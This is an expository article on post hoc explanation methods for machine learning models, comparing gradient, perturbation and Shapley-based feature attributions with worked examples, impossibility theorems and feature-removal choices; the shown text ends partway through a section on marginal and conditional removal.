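# Post hoc explanation methods for machine learning models: how they relate and when each one works

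## What post hoc explanation methods compute and why they are called fragmented

A post hoc explanation method describes what a trained machine learning model's predictions depend on, without changing the model. Such methods exist because many models, such as an image classifier with millions of weights or a forest of a thousand decision trees, are too large for a person to read. A linear model with ten coefficients needs no separate explanation, since anyone can look at the coefficients.

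The most common output is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number indicating how much it mattered to one prediction. The features might be the pixels of an image, the words of a message or the entries in a loan application. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives an early example of why these numbers are useful. It explains a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly. The attribution for one post put the weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no bearing on religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned an accident of the dataset, which its accuracy did not reveal.

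Researchers have since proposed dozens of ways to compute attributions. These methods start from different branches of mathematics and often produce different attributions for the same prediction, which is a large part of why critics call the field fragmented.

### The model, the input and the reference input

We treat the model f as a function that takes an input x with d features and returns a single number. For a classifier, this number is the probability or score of one class, so a user who cares about several classes explains each one separately. An attribution is a vector φ with one entry φᵢ for each feature i.

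Measuring how much a feature mattered requires comparing the actual input with some alternative. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define φᵢ as the contribution of xᵢ to f(x) relative to a reference input r, which they call the baseline. They reason that when people blame an event on a cause, they have in mind what would have happened without it, and the reference input represents that absence. They suggest a black image for image models and an all-zero embedding for text models. Other methods average over a distribution of reference inputs. With a single reference input, a method satisfies completeness if its attributions add up to f(x) − f(r). This property matters most when people use the model's output as a quantity, such as an insurance premium.

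A local explanation explains one prediction, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all its inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature can be very important overall but irrelevant to a particular prediction, and vice versa. The methods defined below are all local.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) also sorts methods by how they compute explanations. Gradient methods differentiate the model, so they need a differentiable model and access to its internals. Perturbation methods change the input and record the effect on the output, which requires only the ability to run the model. A decision forest's output changes in steps, so it has no useful gradient, and its user has to rely on perturbation methods or algorithms written specially for trees.

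### Methods that use gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient itself, taken at the input x:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient for feature i measures how fast the output changes as that feature changes by a tiny amount, and it involves no reference input. Its best-known weakness is that it is zero wherever the function is flat, even if the feature contributed to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-feature network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z for positive z and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, and x must be responsible because it is the only feature. But the function levels off at x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero.

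Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, this product is the coefficient times the feature's value, which is naturally read as the feature's share of the total. In other models, the multiplication has side effects. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) observe in *SmoothGrad* that a pixel with the value 0 always receives an attribution of 0. If black is coded as 0, a classifier may correctly recognise a black ball on a white background even though the ball's pixels all receive an attribution of 0.

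SmoothGrad, the method that gave their paper its name, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

φᵢ = (1/n) · Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

Smilkov and colleagues wanted to reduce the speckle in gradient maps of image classifiers, which they suspected came from meaningless local variation in the derivatives. When they moved between two images that people could not tell apart and that the network classified correctly, the derivatives for a single pixel varied widely. Averaging the gradients over noisy copies of an image reduces this variation. Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the most pleasing maps, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They judged the maps by eye, arguing that there is no true attribution to compare them with. They also acknowledged that the speckle might accurately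 reflect how the network decides, in which case smoothing would hide it.

Integrated Gradients, the proposal of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with flat regions by collecting gradients all the way from the reference input to x along a straight line:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (r + α(x − r)) dα

Here α runs from 0, at the reference input, to 1, at x. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because integrating the rate of change along a path gives the total change between its ends. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximates the integral. On the flat network above, with reference 0, the method assigns the full output change of 1 to x.

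### Methods that alter the input

Occlusion removes one feature, or one patch of an image, and records the drop in the output:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with rᵢ in place of xᵢ)

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations and introduced in the same paper as the newsgroup example, removes features in many combinations and fits a simple model to the results. Let z be a row of switches, one per feature, with 1 for "keep" and 0 for "remove", and let x(z) be the altered input. For text, removal deletes a word; for images it greys out a patch of similar pixels. LIME then looks for the linear function g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ that minimises

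Σ π(z) · [f(x(z)) − g(z)]²

where the sum runs over the sampled switch settings. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the altered input and the original grows, so that nearby inputs count for more. A cap on the number of nonzero coefficients keeps the result short enough to read. Statisticians call a stand-in such as g a surrogate model, and its coefficients are the attribution.

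SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a formula from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. The formula needs a value function v(S), a rule giving the model's output when only the features in the set S count as present. Then

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

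with the sum running over every set S that leaves out feature i. The bracket is what feature i adds when it joins S. The factor in front is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The result, the Shapley value, is therefore the feature's average contribution over all orders in which the features could arrive.

Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the known values of the features in S. A simpler choice, used in the example below, sets every absent feature to its value in a single reference input. With either choice, computing Shapley values exactly requires evaluating v on 2ᵈ sets, more than a million for 20 features, so software approximates them. Kernel SHAP, for example, estimates them with a regression like LIME's but with different weights.

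### One prediction under seven methods

Suppose the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. It predicts 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 for the input (2, 1) and 0 for the reference input (0, 0), so the difference to explain is 5. Feature 1 alone contributes 2, and feature 2 alone contributes 1. The remaining 2 comes from the product x₁x₂, which is an interaction because the two features produce it only together.

The derivatives are ∂f/∂x₁ = 1 + x₂ and ∂f/∂x₂ = 1 + x₁. At (2, 1) the gradient is (2, 3). SmoothGrad also gives (2, 3) at any noise level, because these derivatives are linear in the inputs, so the noise averages out. Gradient times input gives (2 · 2, 1 · 3) = (4, 3).

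Integrated Gradients uses the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), whose points are (2α, α). Feature 1 receives 2 · ∫₀¹ (1 + α) dα = 2 · 1.5 = 3, and feature 2 receives 1 · ∫₀¹ (1 + 2α) dα = 2.

The remaining methods use the model's output with features set to 0: f(0, 0) = 0, f(2, 0) = 2, f(0, 1) = 1 and f(2, 1) = 5. Occlusion attributes 5 − 1 = 4 to feature 1 and 5 − 2 = 3 to feature 2. The Shapley value averages what each feature adds over the two orders in which the features can be introduced. Feature 1 adds 2 if it comes first and 5 − 1 = 4 if it comes second, an average of 3. Feature 2 adds 1 if it comes first and 5 − 2 = 3 if it comes second, an average of 2.

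LIME's coefficients depend on σ. Suppose LIME fits all four switch settings, measures D as the straight-line distance between rows of switches, and leaves out the cap on coefficients. When σ is very large, all four settings have the same weight and the coefficients are (3, 2). At σ = 1 they are about (3.46, 2.46), and they approach (4, 3) when σ is very small.

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum | Ranked first |
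|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 3 | 5 | Feature 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 2 | 3 | 5 | Feature 2 |
| Gradient times input | 4 | 3 | 7 | Feature 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 2 | 5 | Feature 1 |
| Occlusion | 4 | 3 | 7 | Feature 1 |
| LIME | 3 to 4 | 2 to 3 | 5 to 7 | Feature 1 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 2 | 5 | Feature 1 |

One of two reasons the results differ is how each method treats the interaction. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values split its 2 units evenly, 1 to each feature. Occlusion assigns the full 2 units to each feature, because removing either one eliminates the whole product, so its total is too high, at 7. LIME falls between these, depending on σ.

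The other is that the gradient is a rate per unit of the feature, while most of the other methods report an amount of output. Feature 2 has the steeper slope, but feature 1 lies twice as far from the reference. (The gradient's sum of 5 matches the prediction only by coincidence.) The gradient's ranking also depends on the units. If feature 1 is measured in units twice as large, its value is 1 instead of 2 and the gradient becomes (4, 3), which ranks feature 1 first, while Integrated Gradients stays at (3, 2).

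Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree for this function, but they don't always agree. For example, when the function is the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), evaluated at (1, 3) with reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to feature 1, while the Shapley value gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who present this example, call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

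### The charge of fragmentation

Lundberg and Lee wrote in 2017 that it is often unclear how these methods relate and when one is preferable to another. Five years later, Han and colleagues argued that the methods lack a common goal. Some come from function approximation, some from game theory, and some from the wish for clean visualizations. As a result, "explanation" refers to a different mathematical object from one method to the next, and researchers have no shared framework for comparing these objects. Users get conflicting attributions for the same prediction and, without a principled rule for choosing between them, rely on things like personal preference.

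Han and colleagues criticized the field as fragmented and offered a remedy, which included a proof that eight popular methods share one objective. Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, still describes a landscape "so fragmented that we now rely on surveys of surveys".

Part of the charge is weaker than it sounds, because attributions can differ without any of them being wrong. *Position: Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, a paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes treating explanations as statistics of complicated functions. On that view, two attributions can differ as the mean and the median of a set of incomes differ. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give an example of what they call "disagreement without error". For the model x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Integrated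 Gradients returns (1/2, 1/2) with the reference input (0, 0) and (0, 1) with the reference input (1, 0). Only the reference input changes between the two cases. In the second, feature 1 has the same value in the reference input as in the input being explained, so its attribution is zero.

The complaint about guidance still holds. People generally understand when to use the mean and when to use the median, but according to the 2025 position paper, it often remains unclear what attribution algorithms are for. In the two-feature example, the gradient shows which feature to nudge for the largest immediate effect per unit, while dividing the 5 units between the features requires a method with completeness. A finished chart of attributions does not show which of these purposes it suits.

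### The 2026 position paper and its two surveys

The fullest recent statement of this criticism is *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (ICML 2026). They argue that the field mistakenly developed methods before deciding what an explanation should achieve and how to test it. They want priorities to change but don't ask researchers to pause developing methods. Srinivas and Lakkaraju co-wrote both this paper and the one from 2022, so the two are not independent assessments. The newer paper adds data from surveys of the literature and of users.

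It originated in a workshop on applications of explainable AI at NeurIPS 2023. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) recalls that he and his fellow organisers asked for papers about applications but received surprisingly few.

For the literature survey, Moshkovitz and colleagues searched the abstracts of three leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". The survey covered 2023 to 2024, though the results table also has a column for ICLR 2025. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to screen the hits and then answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. Of 617 papers, 77% proposed a new method, 11% formally defined an explainability objective, 56% claimed to test faithfulness (agreement between the explanation and what the model does), and 11% included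 a study with human users.

The language model recorded what papers claim without assessing their merit. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked its answers by answering 25 randomly drawn pairs of paper and question themselves, and agreed with it on 22 (88%). With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The sample also averages only about one check for each of the 20 questions, so it provides almost no evidence about the accuracy of any single percentage.

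The 11% needs particular caution because it comes from asking whether a paper claims a formal mathematical definition of what interpretability or explainability entails. A paper that defines one narrow quantity exactly, as the 2017 paper on Integrated Gradients does, could well receive a "no". Moshkovitz and colleagues give no figure comparable to the 77% for machine learning papers in general, so we can't tell whether explainability papers propose new methods unusually often.

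The survey also covers much more than the methods defined above. Only about a quarter of the papers claimed to be mainly about post hoc explanation, half concerned models built to be interpretable from the start, and 18% were about feature attribution. Any paper that described itself as explainability research could count as such, which Srinivas describes as a problem with the terminology.

The second survey addresses the practical complaint more directly. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 43 people with direct experience of explanation methods about a recent project, then set aside nine who had used only inherently interpretable models. Of the remaining 34, 24 had used feature attribution, by far the most popular class, and their 24 mentions covered 16 different techniques. When asked why they chose their method, with several reasons allowed, 52.9% of the 34 cited ease of implementation or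 good documentation, 47.1% cited popularity, and only 29.4% said that rigorous research backed it. Six of the nine who had used only interpretable models cited rigorous backing.

Eight of the 34 respondents said they had not known which method to use, and nine found it unclear how to set the method's parameters. One such parameter is LIME's σ, which sets the neighbourhood. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that nobody has specified which aspect of an explanation the choice of neighbourhood should control, and in the two-feature example, changing σ can move the value for feature 1 anywhere between 3 and 4. Fifteen respondents did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had either skipped the check or assumed that the explanation was right.

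With 34 people in the sample, each person accounts for 2.9 percentage points, and the gap between "easy to implement" and "rigorous" is eight people. The sample is also mostly academic, with 70.6% from universities and 17.6% from industry, so it provides little evidence about commercial practice. The 24 mentions covered 16 techniques, but Moshkovitz and colleagues concede that this spread may reflect real differences between tasks. It is evidence of fragmentation only when combined with the reasons people gave, since a user who matches the method to the task would be unlikely to name popularity as the reason.

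Fifteen of the same respondents said the methods had helped significantly, and eleven said moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues discount these answers somewhat, because satisfied users may have been more likely to respond and because earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misread.

The paper answers three opposing views. One is that the existing methods are too flawed to build foundations on, so researchers should discard them and try new ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that by foundations they mean clear goals and evaluations for future methods, not theorems about the current ones. Another view is that quick empirical work helps practitioners now, while theory may take years. Moshkovitz and colleagues predict that careful principles will help more in the long run, but the paper offers little evidence for this.

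The most serious objection is that deep learning methods worked long before any theory explained why, and explainability might develop the same way. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning always had a measure of progress, predictive performance on benchmarks, which visibly rose. Explainability has no such measure, so new methods accumulate without anyone being able to tell whether they improve on earlier ones. This seems the strongest part of their case, and the respondents who did not know how to check an explanation give it some support. It also makes their argument conditional, because the objection would regain much of its strength if researchers could agree on what a given explanation is supposed to get right and measure it.

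## Stating the question the explanation must answer

Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application. The applicant wants to know what she could change to get the loan. An auditor wants to know whether the model uses the applicant's postcode, and a manager asks why her score is 30 points below a typical customer's. An engineer wants to know how much a small data-entry error in the applicant's income would change the score. These four questions have different answers, though the bank could give all four people the same chart of attributions.

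Researchers call the decision or inference that someone wants to base on an explanation its end task. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) explain why the end task has to come first. They argue that a statistic has an interpretation only if it makes an intuitive idea precise and the link between the two is clear. Mathematicians achieved this for computability, which several of them defined in different ways that turned out to be equivalent. Attribution methods are all meant to capture which features are "important", but they return different numbers, so they can't all be making the same idea precise. Bordt and colleagues conclude that researchers should design explanations to answer specific questions.

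Their criticism applies more to the word "important" than to the individual quantities. A gradient has a clear meaning as a rate of change, but "important" covers at least four questions, and a gradient answers only one of them.

### Four questions about one feature

A model with one feature is enough to separate the four. Let f(x) = 0.75x² − x, with input x = 1 and reference input x = 0. The output is −0.25 at the input and 0 at the reference.

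*What happens if this feature changes slightly?* The derivative is 1.5x − 1, which is +0.5 at x = 1. Raising x to 1.1 lifts the output to about −0.19, and lowering it to 0.9 drops the output to about −0.29.

*Which change would alter the decision?* Suppose the bank approves the loan once the output reaches 0. The output is 0 at x = 4/3 and at x = 0, so the applicant can raise x by 1/3 or lower it by 1. If she can change x by at most 1/2, only raising it works. The gradient gives her the right direction here but the wrong distance, because a straight line with slope 0.5 would reach 0 after an increase of 1/2. Counterfactual explanations address this question directly by searching for a nearby input with a different outcome.

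The question may be whether the model uses a feature at all. A model uses a feature if its output changes with that feature, but a single attribution can miss this. For example, the model x² − x outputs 0 at both x = 1 and x = 0. A complete method that explains the output at x = 1 against a baseline of x = 0 therefore assigns the feature exactly 0, even though the slope at x = 1 is 1.

*How does the gap from the reference divide among the features?* When there is only one feature, any method that satisfies completeness must assign that feature the whole gap of −0.25.

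| Question | Quantity that answers it | What the user must specify |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if this feature changes slightly? | The gradient | How large a change counts as slight |
| Which change would alter the decision? | The smallest permitted change that crosses the threshold | The threshold and the permitted changes |
| Does the model use this feature at all? | Whether the output ever varies with the feature while the others stay fixed | The inputs that count |
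| How does the gap from the reference divide? | A complete attribution, such as Integrated Gradients or Shapley values | The reference input and a rule for sharing interactions |

The third question is easy to confuse with a question about the world. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise and a second sensor records only the noise. A model that subtracts the second reading from the first recovers the signal. The model needs the second reading even though that reading has no statistical association with the signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists the gradient, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients among the many methods that give suppressor variables nonzero weight. That weight is correct for an auditor who wants to know what the model uses, but it would mislead a scientist looking for variables related to the target.

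### The impossibility theorem

In the one-feature example, the complete attribution is negative while the slope is positive. Someone who reads −0.25 as a reason to reduce the feature in order to raise the output will find that a small reduction lowers the output further. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no way of reading the number can rule out this kind of mistake.

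The end task can be treated as a hypothesis test. The user wants to decide between two claims about how the model behaves in a neighbourhood of x, for example that its output rises with the feature or that it falls. She decides by applying a rule to the attribution, which can be any rule, including a random one. The rule's sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models whose output rises, that it answers "rises". Its specificity is the lowest probability, over all models whose output falls, that it answers "falls". A perfect rule scores 1 on both. A user who ignores the attribution and says "rises" with probability p has sensitivity p and specificity 1 − p.

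The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. There are two further assumptions. Some of the reference distribution must lie outside the neighbourhood, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain piecewise linear functions, as neural networks easily are. Under these conditions, every rule satisfies

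specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so none of them beats guessing in the worst case. A rule that always catches at least 90% of rising models must, for some falling model, give the right answer at most 10% of the time.

The proof uses two models that behave differently near x but have the same attribution. As before, the input is 1 and the reference is 0, and the neighbourhood runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Model A falls linearly from 0 at the reference to −0.35 at 0.8, then rises with slope 0.5. Model B falls linearly from 0 at the reference to −0.15 at 0.8, then continues to fall with slope −0.5. Both models output −0.25 at x = 1, so a complete method gives both an attribution of −0.25. Any rule the user applies to that attribution therefore gives the result "rises" with the same probability p for both models. Sensitivity is then at most p because of Model A, and specificity is at most 1 − p because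 of Model B.

For more features, the construction adds up one-feature functions of this kind. Completeness alone would fix only the total of the attributions, but linearity makes each feature's attribution come from its own function, so the argument applies to each feature separately. If the reference is a distribution, the construction changes each function outside the neighbourhood so that its average over that distribution has the required value. This step needs the first assumption, because if the whole reference distribution lay inside the neighbourhood, any such adjustment would change the behaviour in question.

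A large attribution is no more reliable than a small one, because the same construction works with 100 in place of −0.25. Knowing the model's prediction doesn't help either, since Models A and B make the same prediction at x.

### Experiments on trained networks

A worst-case theorem shows that misleading models exist, but training might rarely produce them, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on trained networks. One task was recourse, which means finding a change that would improve the prediction. The other was recognising spurious features, which amounts to testing whether the output responds to a given feature.

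They scored the methods with ROC curves, which plot the share of true cases caught against the share of other cases wrongly flagged as the cut-off for calling an attribution large varies. Guessing produces the diagonal, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients often came close to it. The comparison also included the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover because they aren't complete.

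These results suggest that the failure also occurs in models that weren't built for a proof, but they don't establish how common it is among trained networks.

### When the gradient is enough

The theorem does not apply to the gradient, because the gradient measures behaviour at x and ignores the reference input. Its sign is right in a small enough neighbourhood of x, provided the derivative is continuous and not zero at x. If the derivative changes by at most M per unit of the feature, it keeps its sign within a distance of |f′(x)|/M of x.

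In the one-feature example, the slope at x = 1 is 0.5 and changes by 1.5 per unit, so the distance is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. The curve does flatten at x = 2/3 and slopes the other way below that. An applicant can rely on the gradient when considering changes of 0.1, but not a change of 0.8.

The guarantee in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* also holds only for small neighbourhoods, and its proof chooses the radius separately for each model. A user with a real network usually doesn't know that radius. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so the gradient describes exactly how the output changes up to the nearest kink, but that kink could be very close. The gradient therefore answers the engineer's question about a small data error well, as long as someone checks that the error is small enough for the particular model.

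### Asking the model directly

Once the user has stated the end task, she can often complete it by running the model on altered inputs and looking at the outputs. To decide whether an applicant should raise or lower a feature, she can try both and compare the results. To find out whether the output responds to a feature within a neighbourhood, she can sample values there and check whether the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues find that this approach can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. The theorem doesn't apply to it, because the user queries the model inside the neighbourhood, where Models A and B differ.

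The cost depends on how rare the behaviour is. If it shows up in a fraction q of the neighbourhood, then n random queries find it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The user needs about 2.3/q queries for a 90% chance of finding a behaviour that occupies a fraction q of the neighbourhood. That is 230 queries when q is 1% and about 23,000 when q is one part in 10,000.

Behaviour is likely to be rare when it depends on several features at once. Suppose the output changes only when each of k features falls in a particular tenth of its range. Then q is 10⁻ᵏ, so four features require about 23,000 queries and six require about 2.3 million, whereas Integrated Gradients needs a few hundred gradient evaluations at most. Questions about a single feature take few queries to answer, so there is little reason to rely on an indirect measure. But a random search can require too many queries when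 the question is about many features changing together, and the user then needs to know something about the model's structure.

An auditor who queries a model can prove that it uses the postcode by finding one input for which changing only the postcode changes the output. If she tries this on a thousand inputs and the output never changes, she can conclude only that any effect is probably rare among inputs like those she sampled.

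### How far the theorem reaches

The bound is a worst case over a rich class of models, so anyone who knows more about the model can do better than the bound. For a linear model with coefficients wᵢ, SHAP and Integrated Gradients with a single reference input r both give feature i the value wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). Dividing by xᵢ − rᵢ recovers wᵢ, which determines how the model responds to any change in that feature.

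Nearly linear models should behave in nearly the same way, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, give a bound that makes this more precise. They consider methods that are complete, give zero to any feature that never affects the output, and satisfy a stronger version of linearity, in which the attribution for a weighted sum of two models is the weighted sum of their attributions. For a smooth model, such a method must return the gradient times the distance from the reference, plus a remainder. If small changes to the model cause only small changes in the attribution, the size of the remainder is at most proportional to the model's greatest curvature.

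In the one-feature example, the gradient times the distance is 0.5 · 1 = 0.5, but the remainder of −0.75 reverses the sign and makes the attribution −0.25. With one feature, the sign can't reverse if the slope at x is greater than half the maximum curvature times the distance to the reference. Moving the reference from 0 to 0.5 satisfies this condition, because the slope of 0.5 is greater than 1.5 · 0.5/2 = 0.375. The attribution becomes −0.25 − (−0.3125) = +0.0625, which has the same sign as the slope. A nearby reference therefore makes a complete attribution more informative about local behaviour, but a user can rely on this only if she has some idea of the curvature.

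Another response is to give up completeness. Taimeskhanov and Garreau regard it as too restrictive and build attributions from those of very simple step functions. One of their choices sets each feature's attribution to the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary over their whole range. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for attributing a language model's outputs to its internal representations and weights, is neither complete nor linear. It learns scores that determine which components to keep under a fixed budget, so adding the same number to every score changes their total but not which components are kept.

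Methods like these fall outside the theorem, but they can still be unreliable for the tasks it considers. With a single feature there is nothing to average over, so the average-output attribution is just f(x). It equals −0.25 for both Model A and Model B, so it is no better for telling which one rises.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses a different problem from the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, although the two sound similar. It proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the existence of different models that fit the data about equally well, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues ask what the attribution of one fixed model reveals.

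### Whether the model uses a feature

Scientists often average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over a dataset and discard the features with small averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, showed that this is not safe in general. They constructed a model with two features and data points that lie on a ring. The first feature's SHAP value is zero at every data point, yet the model's output on the ring depends on that feature.

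This can happen because the common form of SHAP fills in absent features with values from other data points, without regard to the features it keeps. Many of the resulting combinations lie off the ring, and the model's outputs there can cancel out the effect the feature has for points on the ring.

The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data independently, then compute and average the SHAP values on the shuffled data. Shuffling gives the dataset the combinations of feature values that SHAP already uses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero across all these combinations if and only if the model ignores the feature on them. The real data points are among these combinations, so a feature whose SHAP value is zero on all of them is also safe to drop for real data.

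They also have a result for small but nonzero averages. For a model with d features and outputs between 0 and 1, if the average on shuffled data is at most ε, then some function that doesn't use the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. A similar bound holds for Kernel SHAP, with an extra term for finite-sample error.

The bound is informative only when d²ε is below 0.25, because a function that always returns 0.5 already has a squared error of at most 0.25. With 20 features, the average has to be below about 0.0006. The bound also applies to the average error over shuffled data, so the error could be larger on the real data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for eliminating features, and that they wanted to establish when a widespread practice is sound.

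This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which limits what the attribution for one input reveals about the model near that input. The positive result combines attributions from many inputs to answer a question about all of them. An auditor who wants to show that a model does not use postcodes should therefore not rely on one applicant's attribution chart, or even on the charts of every past applicant.

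### Which change would alter the decision

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some models, no attribution method, complete or not, can be both recourse sensitive and robust. A method is recourse sensitive if its attributions point towards a reachable input with a good enough outcome whenever there is one. People often also want robustness, meaning that a small change in the input never makes the attribution jump.

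One of their examples is a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person stands out from the background. Let x be the difference in brightness between the person and the background. Suppose the website accepts pictures with x² ≥ 1, and a user can change x by at most 1.1. A user at x = 0.5 can reach 1 but not −1, so a useful attribution must be positive. At x = −0.5, the user can reach only −1, so it must be negative. If the attribution changes continuously between these two pictures, it must be zero somewhere. The user with that picture could get it accepted by changing x in at least one direction, but an attribution of zero doesn't indicate which.

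The gradient of x² has this defect at x = 0. SmoothGrad is provably robust, so it must also fail to provide recourse for some models. Counterfactual explanations always provide recourse when it exists, so they must be discontinuous for some models.

Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning a set of attributions, so that the user in the middle would learn that both directions work. If recourse is the end task, one could instead accept the jump. Two people with almost identical pictures would then receive opposite advice, and both could follow it successfully. The problem does not arise for some models, including linear ones.

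### What complete attributions can still answer

The impossibility theorem does not rule out an answer to the manager's question. She wants to know how much each feature contributes to the gap between this applicant's score and a typical customer's, and completeness guarantees that the contributions add up to that gap. In the one-feature example, −0.25 is the correct answer to her question, even though it would serve the applicant badly.

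With several features, the same total can be divided in different ways. In the two-feature example from the previous section, (3, 2) and (4, 1) both add up to 5. Sarpong and Commey argue that such numbers are meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind them, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. The assumptions they identify include the choice of reference input and value function. To interpret her chart, the manager needs to know who the "typical customer" is and what the bank did to the model's input when it treated the applicant's income as absent.

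## Deciding what it means to remove a feature

Most models cannot run with an input missing. To measure what an applicant's income contributed to a bank model's score, we have to replace it with something else, such as a fixed figure, the incomes of randomly chosen customers, or the incomes of customers who resemble the applicant in other respects. These substitutes can produce very different attributions for the same model and applicant, and the last can give credit to a feature that the model never uses.

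### Three choices behind 26 methods

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, found that 26 explanation methods work by removing features, and that three choices specify each one: a removal rule, a model behaviour and a summary. The removal rule supplies the value function v(S) from the first section. The behaviour is what the user tracks as features are removed, such as the prediction or its error. The summary condenses the results for up to 2ᵈ sets of features into something a person can read.

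| Method | How it removes features | Behaviour it tracks | How it summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Conditional removal in its definition, marginal removal in Kernel SHAP | Prediction | Shapley value |
| LIME for images | Default values, such as grey | Prediction | Coefficients of a fitted linear model |
| LIME for tables | Random values that differ from the original | Prediction | Coefficients of a fitted linear model |
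| Occlusion | Zeros | Prediction | Effect of removing each feature alone |
| Meaningful Perturbations | Blurring | Prediction | Small set whose removal lowers the output most |
| Permutation tests | Marginal removal | Error over a whole dataset | Effect of removing each feature alone |

Meaningful Perturbations searches an image for a small region that sharply lowers the predicted class's score when blurred. A permutation test shuffles one feature's values across a dataset and measures how much the model's error rises, so it gives a global explanation.

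The choice of behaviour can reverse the meaning of a result. Suppose a model predicts 1 with a feature present and 0 with it removed, so the feature adds 1 to the prediction. If the correct answer is 0, the feature also adds 1 to the squared error, and a method that measures effects on error will score it as harmful.

The three choices are independent of one another. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), the longer version of the paper, builds and compares more than 60 new methods by recombining these choices. It treats every unused combination as a viable method, which seems generous, since a combination can be well defined without answering any question a user has. The framework is more useful for comparing existing methods. For instance, Kernel SHAP and an older method, Quantitative Input Influence, differ only in how they remove features.

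The framework also shows that some methods remove features incompletely. If a feature is absent, v(S) should not depend on its value. Blurring a photograph destroys only fine detail, so a blurred mountain is still recognizable. The problem is less obvious in LIME for tables, which replaces a value with one drawn from the other possible values, so the replacement depends on the original value. Covert and colleagues conclude that neither technique fully removes features.

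Gradient methods fall outside the 26, though Integrated Gradients still needs a reference input and so inherits part of the problem.

### Reference, marginal and conditional removal

Most of the debate about removal concerns three value functions. Here, x_S denotes the values of the features that are kept, and "rest" denotes the removed features.

Reference removal takes the absent values from a single reference input r:

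v(S) = f(x_S, r_rest)

Marginal removal takes them from the data, ignoring the features that stay, and averages the outputs:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Conditional removal also averages over the data, but only over cases that match the features that stay:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Under marginal removal, the bank would replace a customer's income with the incomes of randomly chosen customers when it runs the model. Under conditional removal, it would use the incomes of customers with the same job, age and debts. Many papers call marginal removal "interventional" and conditional removal "observational".

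Marginal removal repeats reference removal with many randomly drawn reference inputs. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes it as computing the Shapley values against each reference input and averaging the results.

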